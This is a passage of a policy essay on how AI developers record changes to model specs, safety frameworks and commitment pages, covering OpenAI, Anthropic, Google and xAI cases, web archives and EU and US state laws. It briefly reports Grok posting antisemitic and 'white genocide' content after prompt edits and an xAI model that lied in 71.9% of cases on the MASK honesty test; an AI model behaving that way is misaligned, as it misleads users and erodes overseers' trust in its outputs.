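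The scores have other limits. GPT-5 Thinking both graded the test and got the highest score. The public prompts cover only text conversations, and OpenAI measures agents' behaviour with separate internal tests. Outsiders therefore can't use this test to tell whether the October 2026 change to the rule on side effects affected how agents behave.

### Can a reader tell which version a model was trained on?

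Readers can currently only guess from the dates which version of the Model Spec a model was trained on. Guo and Wolfe don't name a version for any of the six models they scored, or for the copy they gave to the grader. On 17 November 2026, less than three weeks after publishing the latest Model Spec, OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra for developers. The release note covers the model's performance, inputs and pricing, but not the rules used to train it. OpenAI might have used the October text, the August text or an internal draft of either.

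A model update released on the same day as a new Model Spec may be unrelated to it. On the day of the October release, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT for some users to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Neither release note mentions the other, so the company could have planned the two changes separately.

Some models may not match a single version of the specification, because training takes place in stages and OpenAI may revise the rules between them. OpenAI could still publish the commit identifier of the text it was working towards when it finished a model, along with any sections it had not yet trained the model to follow. This would take a line or two in each model's release note. Researchers could then choose the right text for their tests, and users could tell whether a rule the model broke was older or newer than the model.

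### What other developers publish

Developers have few examples to follow when they decide how to keep such records. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe that developers around the world have begun to publish model specs, but that little independent guidance exists for writing them. They propose some guidance and identify eight open problems.

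Anthropic published a new version of its equivalent, Claude's constitution, in January 2026 and, like OpenAI, dedicated it to the public domain, so outsiders may keep and compare copies. It is unclear whether Anthropic keeps a changelog or an archive of every earlier text. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action, a difference that affects how useful a diff would be. When OpenAI moves a rule from root to user level, one word changes and the formal meaning of the change is fairly clear. If Anthropic rewrites a paragraph about what makes a good character, a diff will mark every altered word, but readers may reasonably disagree about whether Claude should now act differently.

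Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. It is not yet known whether the company will keep the draft online after it adopts a final text. If it does, the public can see what changed after consultation, which OpenAI's repository doesn't show for the Model Spec.

xAI has used GitHub for a different kind of text. In May 2025 an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts in a public repository. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that a model receives at the start of a conversation, so an edit can change the model's behaviour immediately, without any retraining. This makes it easier to connect a commit with a change in behaviour. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages, people could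 see in the repository that xAI had deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

Readers can't confirm from the repository that Grok is running the published prompt, because xAI has to copy each change into it. An employee who edits the live prompt without permission is unlikely to update the public copy. It is unclear how completely xAI has updated the repository in 2026.

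## What can readers find out when a policy page has no version history?

If a developer overwrites a policy page and keeps no history, readers can learn what it used to contain only from copies saved while the old text was still up. Most of these copies are held by third parties. In early 2025, outsiders noticed that Anthropic and Google had removed commitments from their pages. They found most of the missing wording but couldn't always tell what its removal meant.

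### The commitments on these pages

When a developer overwrites a policy page, the old wording is no longer on its website, and at best a "last updated" date shows that something changed. Companies often use such pages for commitments outside their numbered policies, such as voluntary pledges, statements of principle and transparency hubs, where they describe their safety practices in one place. OpenAI's help-centre summaries have the same weakness.

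These pages can contain many promises. Anthropic's voluntary commitments hub listed 72 from the previous 16 months when it launched, according to MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*.

In 2023, AI companies made some of their best-known pledges to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) lists eight, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what models can do. The companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". If a pledge disappears from a company's page, readers can't tell whether the company has withdrawn it, believes that a law has replaced it or has just tidied the page. The US National Archives keeps the White House text, so readers can still find the wording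 of the pledge, but they lose the company's own statement that it still follows it.

### The White House pledges on Anthropic's hub

In March 2025 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, reported on X that the White House commitments no longer appeared on Anthropic's transparency hub. The commitments included promises to share information on managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The hub still included pledges on image-based sexual abuse.

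Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in the thread that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He acknowledged that the edit had caused confusion and said that Anthropic still followed the White House commitments.

If Clark was right, the commitments themselves had not changed, so this was not strictly a silent edit. But readers had to rely on Clark's word. A one-line changelog entry would probably have prevented the confusion.

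Anthropic has since improved the hub's record, and by July 2026 the page offered archived content for each half-year since January 2025. If each archive shows the page as it stood on a single day, the one for January to June 2025 can't show the text both before and after the March edit. It is also unclear whether Anthropic restored the 2023 pledges to its list. Most sections of the July 2026 text name the commitments they relate to, which include the White House pledges on image-based sexual abuse but not the 2023 pledges.

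Outside copies can show smaller changes to the hub. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic continue upholding these principles* has part of the text dated 29 January 2026, which readers can compare with the text dated 23 July. In January, Anthropic wrote that its scaling policy had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for autonomous AI research. By July, the weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic mentioned radiological and nuclear threats only under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic had also added misaligned AI systems to the thresholds. The new date shows none of these changes, but readers who suspect one can check the archived versions of the scaling policy.

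### The weapons pledge in Google's AI principles

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after employees objected to its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to help weapons systems identify targets. The principles included a list of four "AI applications we will not pursue". On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a new text that has no such list.

| 2018 list | Closest wording in the new principles |
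|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, Google will proceed only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google develops AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons whose main purpose is to injure people | None |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | A general aim of promoting privacy and security |
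| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight and due diligence "to align with" those principles |

Gizmodo's *Google Lifts Self-Imposed Ban on Using AI for Weapons and Surveillance* argued that the last of these changes gives Google much more freedom. It used to rule out a class of technology and now describes a process instead.

Google announced the revision in *Responsible AI*, a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that the company was updating its principles "to focus on three core tenets", and described the spread of AI, global competition and the need for democracies to lead. They did not mention weapons, surveillance or the deleted list. They also announced a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework and listed three things it included, so they gave more detail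 about changes to the framework, which has version numbers, than about changes to the principles, which have none.

Under Zhu's criteria, the post therefore does not announce the change. When asked about the change, a Google spokesperson referred the news agency AFP to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). OODA Loop's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* adds that a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about the company's policies on weapons and surveillance.

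Google had the old principles on at least two pages, which it treated differently. It left the 2018 blog post online with the weapons pledge intact. In a note added at the top, dated 4 February 2025, Google said it had "made updates" and directed readers to its AI site for the latest text. Readers of the old post can tell that the principles have changed, but have to compare the two texts to find out how.

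Google overwrote the principles page on its AI site. A December 2025 copy of the page, *Our AI Principles*, has no date, no history and no link to the earlier text, and the PDF edition, *AI Principles*, has no date or version number. Readers of the current principles see no sign that the company once ruled out weapons. A later report by Google (2026) is no more specific, saying that the revision reflects the company's "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

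Reporters used other people's copies of Google's AI principles to identify the deletion of language on weapons. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) relied on screenshots of the page in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* quoted an archived copy from 22 February 2024.

Google itself also left a copy of the old text online, apparently by accident. In July 2026, *AI Responsibility*, a bilingual page on its Chinese site for developers, still contained the promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons, and a visitor could easily mistake it for current policy.

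The Chinese site's copy also differs from the 2018 post. It omits a sentence about avoiding unjust impacts on people and adds a warning that the list of banned applications "may evolve". The warning helps Google's case because it shows that the company had reserved the right to change the list, but readers of the blog post would not know about it. Readers need a copy of the page itself to establish what it used to contain, because similar text elsewhere on the site may not match.

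### Who keeps copies

The Internet Archive is a good place to start. Open Terms Archive saves fewer pages but checks them on a schedule. Its Bremen collection checks 56 documents from 12 AI services twice a day, but it began only in November 2025, too late for either of the cases above.

A law clinic at Sciences Po, a French university, created an earlier Open Terms Archive collection for a research project, and volunteers took it over when the project ended. It ran from 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025 and tracked 141 documents from 48 services, also twice a day. A reader looking for a text from early 2025 should therefore try this older collection. But both collections mainly follow providers' terms and policies, so a page of principles or a transparency hub may not be in either.

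ConductAtlas, the automated tracker, monitors 59 AI platforms. It checks pages daily where it can and marks those it can't yet monitor, which in October 2026 included its only document for Google DeepMind. By 21 October 2026, it had recorded no change to Google's AI principles page since first capturing it, but it can't show whether the page was edited before that capture.

ConductAtlas uses an AI model to write its summaries, which can contain important errors. Google's text describes developing AI "where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". ConductAtlas interprets this as a commitment to develop AI "only where" that is true. Adding "only" turns a description of what Google does into a limit on what it may do, so readers should rely on the saved text. ConductAtlas labels its interpretations as its own and shows the original text above them.

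The Midas Project's staff also judge whether companies keep to their policies, and its Watchtower dashboard tracks both changes and violations (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the threshold did not apply to coding models. To judge a dispute like this, people need the exact wording in force on the day of the release.

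### How often an archive needs to save a page

Suppose that a developer changes a page and changes it again three days later. An archive that saves the page every 30 days records the short-lived wording only if a snapshot falls within those three days. If the edit is equally likely to happen at any point between snapshots, the chance is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. More generally:

chance of capture = time the wording stands ÷ time between snapshots (up to 100%)

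If an archive saves a policy page twice a day at even intervals, it will take about six snapshots of a wording that stays up for three days, so it will capture that wording if its software is working. It has only a 50% chance of capturing a wording that stays up for six hours.

A monthly archive can also make a page look more stable than it was. If the developer changes the text and restores the original three days later, the snapshots before and after will probably be identical.

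The spacing of the snapshots matters as well as their number. If an archive takes two snapshots every 30 days, 15 days apart, it has a 20% chance of capturing a wording that stays online for three days. If it takes them on consecutive days and then waits 29 days, the chance falls to about 13%, because both snapshots would often capture the same wording.

Snapshots also limit how precisely readers can date an edit, because they show only that it happened between the last copy of the old text and the first copy of the new one. The copy of Google's principles that Neowin quoted was 348 days old when Google announced the revision, so a reader with just that copy and the new page could have dated the deletion only to within about a year. Google's announcement and the dated note on its 2018 post narrowed the range.

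In the earlier example, the word "major" was added on 3 March. A reader who had archived copies only from 15 February and 17 March could not tell whether an untested release on 1 March broke the promise. With copies saved twice a day, the reader could date the edit to within 12 hours.

These calculations assume that every snapshot works. Even if each one independently failed half the time, all six in a three-day period would fail only once in 64 cases. But failures tend to come in runs. After a website redesign, for instance, the software may not find the policy text until somebody repairs it, and a week-long failure could completely hide wording that was online for only three days. Open Terms Archive asks volunteers to help "restore failing terms" for this reason.

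### False alarms

Frequent checks also produce false alarms, because software can mistake a change in a page's layout for a change in the policy. For example, Open Terms Archive's filter can fail to remove part of a menu after a redesign. If the company then adds Portuguese to its language menu, the new word looks like an addition to the policy. A site that chooses the language by the visitor's location could cause a bigger error, because a policy recorded in German one day and English the next would seem completely rewritten.

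Someone has to read and dismiss these alerts. The Bremen collection makes 112 checks a day, or about 41,000 a year. If one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, its staff would have about 40 to dismiss each year.

Hashes can help readers tell text changes from layout changes when they get an alert. For each saved page, ConductAtlas publishes one hash of the file and another of the text it extracted. If only the layout has changed, the file's hash will differ but the text's hash should stay the same. The text's hash can also change when ConductAtlas updates its extraction software, so ConductAtlas records which version it used.

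An alert that begins with a cosmetic change can also include a substantive one. In October 2026, ConductAtlas reported that xAI had replaced its name with "SpaceXSI" in its terms of service and updated the effective date. The same revision required customers to resolve disputes in Texas courts.

Readers sometimes can't tell from saved copies whether a company edited a page. ConductAtlas's September 2026 capture of Google's AI principles includes a sentence about "robust mitigations" that is missing from the December 2025 copy. Google may have added it, or the sentence may have been in an expandable part of the page that only one of the tools captured.

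## What do laws, codes and reform proposals ask developers to keep?

The EU's Code of Practice and three US state laws require the largest AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks, but none requires them to keep the old text online. The Code calls for a changelog, but developers may give it only to the regulator. The state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, require developers to justify each material change publicly, but not to list what changed. Some reformers have asked for public archives, but the best-known standards concern online services in general or the AI models themselves, so few would cover every policy that matters for safety.

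### The changelog in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives them one way to show they meet those duties. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. Companies that sign the chapter must adopt a safety framework.

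Under Measure 1.3, a company that updates its framework must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and the date of the change. The measure applies to "any update", so a company can't skip an entry because it considers a change minor. The entry "Clarified scope" would not be enough for the invented developer that promised to test every model and then inserted the word "major". The developer would have to say that it now tests only its major models, and explain why.

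Companies must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. The assessment must cover any breaches since the previous assessment and the reasons for them. Someone with both the framework and the assessment could therefore see whether a company had loosened a rule soon after breaking it. However, the Code requires companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, not each assessment.

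A company must give the AI Office unredacted access to an update within five business days of confirming it. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The company doesn't have to wait for a reply, so a new rule may already be in force when the AI Office first reads it.

The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, companies have to publish a summary of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if all their models count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

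The measure on public summaries does not mention the changelog. A company could publish a summary of its new framework without explaining how it differs from the old one. Only the AI Office would then see the full list of changes, and it must respect the confidentiality of what it receives. Companies may publish more, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind already include changelogs in their frameworks.

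### What the Code requires companies to keep

The Code has several rules on keeping records, but none clearly covers old frameworks:

- **Model documentation.** This is a technical description of a model, which the company gives to the AI Office on request and in part to businesses that build on the model. The company must keep previous versions until 10 years after it placed the model on the market. For a model released on 1 September 2026, it would have to keep a version that it replaced in 2027 until September 2036.
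- **Safety documentation.** The company must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards for at least 10 years after release.
- **Incident records.** The company must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years.

The AI Office should still end up with a set of old frameworks, because it receives every update, but the public can't read them. Companies must also keep track of "key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show them to the AI Office. A decision to relax a threshold would presumably count, but the Code doesn't clearly apply the 10-year period to these records.

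The Code also affects model specifications through the Model Report, which a company must send the AI Office before releasing a model. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. It must also specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the model's system prompt. Updated reports need a changelog on the same terms as frameworks. A company must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, so the AI Office could receive a fairly regular record of how the intended behaviour has changed.

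The Code lets companies supply the specification through a link, which could leave a gap in this record. If the company later overwrites the linked page, the AI Office's copy of the report will point to the new text, and nobody can use it to check the old one. A link to a dated copy, such as those OpenAI publishes for its Model Spec, avoids the problem.

Only one rule in the Code, on copyright, gives outsiders a right to automatic notice of a change. Companies that collect training data from the web must publish information about their crawlers and offer rightsholders a way to be notified automatically when that information changes, such as a web feed. The same technology would work for people who rely on a safety framework, but the Code has no similar rule for them.

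### Who has signed, and who enforces the Code

Signing is optional. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the changelog rule, and Meta had declined to sign. The list may have changed since then.

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies that don't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act but can show compliance by other means. These companies have therefore not promised to keep a changelog. For companies that do sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have complied with the Act.

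The same overview gives the timetable as it stood in July 2025. The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, for example by demanding information or ordering a recall, until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market, enforcement was due to start in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). It is too early to tell how closely the AI Office will read changelogs or how it will respond to vague ones.

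### California's 30-day rule

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It places the most duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to "clearly and conspicuously" publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Unlike under the EU Code, the justification is public. The statute doesn't require a changelog, version number, date or redline.

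The justification could therefore be uninformative. The invented developer might publish its new page with the sentence "We have focused our testing commitment on the models that pose the greatest risk." That gives a reason, but a reader who had never seen the old page couldn't tell that the company used to test everything. A regulator might reasonably argue that a company can't justify a change without identifying it, but the statute doesn't explicitly require the company to do so.

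The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines 12 terms for these rules, including "deploy" and "property", but not "material". The statute requires developers to describe what triggers an update to the framework and how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, but it doesn't require them to explain how they decide that a change to the framework is material.

The developer is therefore the first to judge whether a change is material, and it has an interest in the answer. Under SB 53, the outcome of a dispute like the one between Anthropic and Greenblatt over the insider-threat footnote would determine whether a company had to give the public any reasons for the change. Zhu's criteria would settle many such cases, but no court has to use them. The statute also doesn't address a series of small edits, each arguably immaterial, that together weaken a framework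 a great deal.

**The statute lets a developer replace its published framework and delete the earlier text.** Its only retention rule for frameworks concerns redactions. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Oddly, there is no such rule for the passages it published. This section of the statute would not have required Anthropic to keep the missing earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework online.

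**A change can take effect before the public learns of it.** If the invented developer added "major" on 3 March, it would have until 2 April to publish the new text. On 20 March, its staff could already be following the narrower rule while its website still showed the promise to test every model. The statute penalises developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks, but it doesn't specify which text counts during those 30 days. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing each change before it applies.

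It can also be unclear which document the rule covers. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI and Anthropic each have a main safety policy and a second document for regulatory purposes. The definition seems broad enough to include both documents, but a company might argue that only the second is its legal framework and that the 30-day rule doesn't apply to the first.

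### Could a change note break the law?

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules don't mention changelogs, but they apply to statements in general, so they could cover a changelog entry about a safety commitment.

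Suppose that the developer's page is part of its safety framework and that the testing it describes is meant to catch catastrophic risks. The result would probably depend on what the company wrote about the added word:

- "Corrected typing errors" would be false, and it would concern how the company manages risk. If the edit mattered, this entry would be the easiest to challenge.
- "Clarified scope" would be harder to challenge. The statute exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The company could argue that it had always meant major models, and its old test records would help to show whether that was true.
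- With no entry at all, there might be no statement to challenge. But if the edit was material, the company would have broken the separate duty to publish a justification.

The outdated page might itself be misleading, because from 3 March to 2 April a visitor would read a promise that the company no longer kept. The 30-day period suggests that lawmakers accepted some delay, but the statute doesn't exempt the old page from the rule on misleading statements.

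The rule covers only catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The rule would not cover a misleading entry about a ban on dating apps or a rule on legal advice. In such cases people would have to rely on general consumer law, which FTC staff discussed in their 2024 warning about privacy terms.

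Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are limited to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest companies. A company may worry less about the fine than about an official finding that it misled the public about catastrophic risk. To prove a case about a change note, the Attorney General would need the earlier text, which the statute doesn't require the company to keep.

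### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it lacked "adequate specificity" and announced that she and the legislature had agreed on changes. The amendments brought the act into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

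The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. It doesn't define "material" or require developers to keep old versions public. It also has the same rule on misleading statements and the same good-faith exception as California's law.

The amendment also removed a requirement in the original bill, S. 6953-B, that developers keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with records and dates of any revisions, for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Developers would not have had to publish these records, but investigators could have relied on them.

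New York can still add such a duty without passing another act. The office that administers the law, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, may consider further publication requirements if they would support safety and transparency. One option named in the act is having companies send their frameworks to the office. If the office required this for every revision, it would build up its own set of old texts, as the EU's AI Office should. This power also seems to cover a rule that companies keep earlier versions on their websites.

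On 17 November 2026, New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and the office has opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its main duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act has the same 30-day rule but adds an annual independent audit. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the section that contains the rule and describe any material departures from it.

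The audit could make the 30-day rule much more effective. An auditor has to compare the current framework with earlier ones to decide whether a developer has published every material change. The act entitles auditors to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer that threw away its old texts would find it hard to show that it had complied. The public would benefit indirectly, because the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

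| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | August 2025 for new models; enforcement planned from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Which changes count | Any update | Material modifications | Material modifications | Material modifications |
| What the developer must produce | Changelog, version number and date | New text and justification | New text and justification | New text and justification |
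| Deadline | Five business days after approval | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who must receive it | AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
| Duty to keep old frameworks public | No | No | No | No |
| Independent check | AI Office can read each update | None specific to changes | None specific to changes | Annual audit |
| Maximum penalty | Set by the AI Act, not the Code | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

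California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations. Such an employee could tell the Attorney General about a change the company made but did not publish. The amended New York act has no similar section.

The state laws hardly cover usage policies. When a frontier developer of any size releases a new model, it must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on how people may use the model. Each report is therefore a dated record of some of the rules. But a developer that changes those rules between releases doesn't have to publish a new report or explain the change. None of the three laws requires developers to publish a model specification.

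### Proposals for public histories

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that grades technology and telecoms companies on how they treat users' rights, has one of the most direct standards. Its 2020 indicators on changes to terms of service assess whether a company notifies users directly, how and how far in advance it does so, and whether it keeps a public archive or change log. Similar indicators cover changes to privacy policies, advertising rules and policies on algorithms.

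Ranking Digital Rights wrote these indicators for online platforms and telecoms companies, two years before ChatGPT appeared. They suit usage policies well, since these work much like terms of service, but they suit safety frameworks less well, because the people who most need to hear of a change may be regulators or researchers who don't have an account. Companies can also meet the indicators with either an archive or a change log, so a company with one-sentence log entries and no old texts might get credit even though readers could not check the log.

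The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023, scored ten AI developers on 100 indicators. One indicator covers a public change log and another a versioning protocol. Both concern the model, so a developer could meet them while overwriting its usage policy every month. Bommasani later vice-chaired the group that drafted the EU Code's transparency chapter, which also requires companies to keep previous versions of documents about models rather than policies.

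METR (2025) addresses the subject more directly, in a template for safety frameworks based partly on the EU Code. The template has sections on record keeping and public documentation and ends with a changelog, so a company that followed it and published the whole document would also publish its list of changes. However, the template covers only safety frameworks, and companies are free to ignore it.

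Watchdogs such as the Midas Project have tracked changes to companies' policies. Their work shows which changes companies failed to explain, but it doesn't oblige a company to keep anything.

None of these standards would give every safety-relevant policy a dated public history. A rule that did so could borrow most of its wording from existing texts. The EU Code already describes a good changelog entry and sets a 10-year period for keeping old versions of model documentation. SB 53 requires clear and conspicuous publication. Lawmakers would mainly have to decide which documents to cover.

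Lawmakers could list the types of document a rule covers, such as safety frameworks, usage policies, model specifications and pages of voluntary commitments. Companies would know which documents were covered, but they could avoid the rule by moving a promise to a type of page that wasn't on the list. Lawmakers could instead cover any public commitment about severe risks, wherever it appears. This would be harder to avoid, but it might also cover blog posts and interviews, and it would miss usage rules on subjects such as medical advice. A list would probably work better if companies also had to log any promise they moved elsewhere. OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework shows why this would help.

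### Objections and replies

**Cost.** Leaving an old file online costs very little, but accurate changelog entries take staff time because someone has to compare the texts, collect the reasons and get the wording approved. If each entry took five working days, the entries for Anthropic's eight revisions to its scaling policy between September 2023 and July 2026 would have taken 40 working days over almost three years, which a company of its size can easily spare. A start-up with a dozen policies and no legal team might struggle. Existing rules already require less of smaller companies. The state laws reserve their framework duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the EU Code lets smaller companies provide less detail in their Model Reports. A general rule could require all developers to keep old texts but only large ones to write full entries.

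**Security-sensitive text.** Safety frameworks can contain details that would help an attacker, such as how a company protects its model weights. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, one commentator expects companies to redact their frameworks more heavily than their transparency reports. Redaction is more difficult when earlier versions stay public. If a company publishes a detail in one version and redacts it in the next, anyone can find it by looking up the redacted passage in the earlier text.

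Security is a good reason to redact particular passages from an old version, but not to delete the whole version. In most cases the information is already exposed, because outside archives may have saved the page while it was public. Deleting the old version would then inconvenience ordinary readers more than a determined attacker. A company that has published something dangerous by mistake could redact the passage from the archived copy as well as the current one, add a dated note and keep the original privately. The state laws already require a similar procedure for redactions in current documents.

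If developers log every trivial edit, readers may miss the changes that matter. The EU Code creates this risk by requiring a changelog for any update. The state laws avoid it by covering only material changes, but they let the developer decide what is material, and developers have often described significant changes as minor or as clarifications.

A company can avoid both problems by saving every version automatically and keeping the changelog short. The changelog can describe important changes in full and cover the rest in one line, such as "Also corrected spelling in sections 2 and 5." Readers who doubt the company's judgement about which changes are important can run a diff on the archived versions, whereas without an archive they would have to trust the company much more.

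A company's lawyers may worry that a frank change-log entry will be used against it. An entry that reads "We no longer test small models" would be more useful to someone suing over a small model than one that reads "Clarified scope". The state laws add to this worry by penalising both misleading statements and failures to follow a published framework.

But vague entries carry legal risks too, at least where these laws apply. A company that conceals a material change may break the rule on justifications, the rule on misleading statements or both, while an accurate entry made in good faith is fairly safe. A company accused of breaking a promise can also use old versions to show that the promise wasn't in force on the day in question. The state laws don't require companies to justify changes to usage policies or model specifications, so the legal incentive to be specific is weaker there, and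 a cautious lawyer might still prefer a vague entry.

The most serious objection is probably that companies would become reluctant to publish or improve their policies. If every change brings headlines and accusations, a company might write vaguer commitments that it never needs to revise, leave a flawed rule in place, or stop publishing documents that no law requires. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since its October 2025 usage policy set off a rumour about a ban that already existed.

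The state laws reduce this risk for safety frameworks by requiring large developers to publish one and review it every year, but a company could still make its commitments vaguer. It could also withdraw its model specification, and the public would then know less than it does with an imperfect record.

Experience so far is mildly reassuring. Anthropic has kept revising its scaling policy, and OpenAI its Model Spec, while leaving a public record of the changes. But both companies chose to keep these records, so their example doesn't show how a more reluctant company would respond to a legal duty. Lawmakers could limit the risk that companies publish less by first requiring them only to preserve what they have chosen to publish, which would add little to the cost of publishing it. They could add a duty to explain changes once they had seen whether the first duty led companies to publish less.

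## Do these practices prevent silent edits?

Public records make silent edits much easier to detect but don't prevent them, and there is little evidence that the records make developers less willing to weaken a policy. Each of these claims needs different evidence, though people often treat them as one.

### What the evidence would have to show

Strictly speaking, a silent edit is one missing from the record, so a complete record would rule out silent edits by definition. But developers that keep records may still leave some edits out. To find out, someone would have to save copies of a policy at short, regular intervals and check every change against the developer's own list. One omission would disprove the claim that keeping a record always prevents silent edits. Showing that records make silent edits rarer would also require figures for similar developers that keep no record.

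Outsiders have found some harmless omissions, such as the two different files labelled version 2.1 of Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's unlogged correction of "appropriate" to "inappropriate". So a company that keeps a changelog may still not log every change. Zhu's figures don't show how common such omissions are, because they cover more than strictly silent edits.

A simple experiment could test whether records make changes easier to detect. A researcher could give one group of readers the current policy and its changelog, give another group the old text as well, and count how many known changes each group found. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but the cases strongly suggest that having the old text helps. People found OpenAI's dropped promise of independent audits and Google DeepMind's narrower rules on when to reassess a model by comparing texts, after the changelogs had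 failed to reveal either change.

Old texts also protect companies from false accusations. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), an outside reader's comparison of the first two versions of the scaling policy, accused Anthropic of falsely presenting a danger threshold as only an early warning. An Anthropic employee disagreed. Another reader checked the 2023 policy and the test report, and concluded that the company had used a poor test but had not clearly changed its policy. The author then withdrew the accusation.

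The claim that these practices deter companies from weakening their commitments is the hardest to test, because a deterred change is never made. No public evidence shows whether this happens. Internal drafts might show that a company abandoned a change because the public would see it. A researcher could also compare how often companies weaken their commitments before and after they start keeping a record, though competition and new laws would also affect the result.

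Keeping records doesn't deter every weakening of a policy. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected most updates to be incremental. It foresaw a "substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes this clause beside its replacement in the October 2024 version, a footnote that lets Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful developer passes a threshold. The changelog for that version doesn't mention the new condition.

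The February 2026 rewrite went further. In the current policy, Anthropic justifies the change by warning that less careful developers could race ahead if a responsible one paused, but it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore publicly loosened its commitments without the kind of emergency it had described in 2023.

There is weak evidence that publicity leads to corrections. Anthropic clarified version 3.0 after readers complained about its wording, and Jack Clark promised a fix when the White House pledges disappeared from the company's transparency hub. In both cases the company responded to criticism after publishing a change, so neither shows that the prospect of criticism deterred any changes.

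### The records against the seven tests

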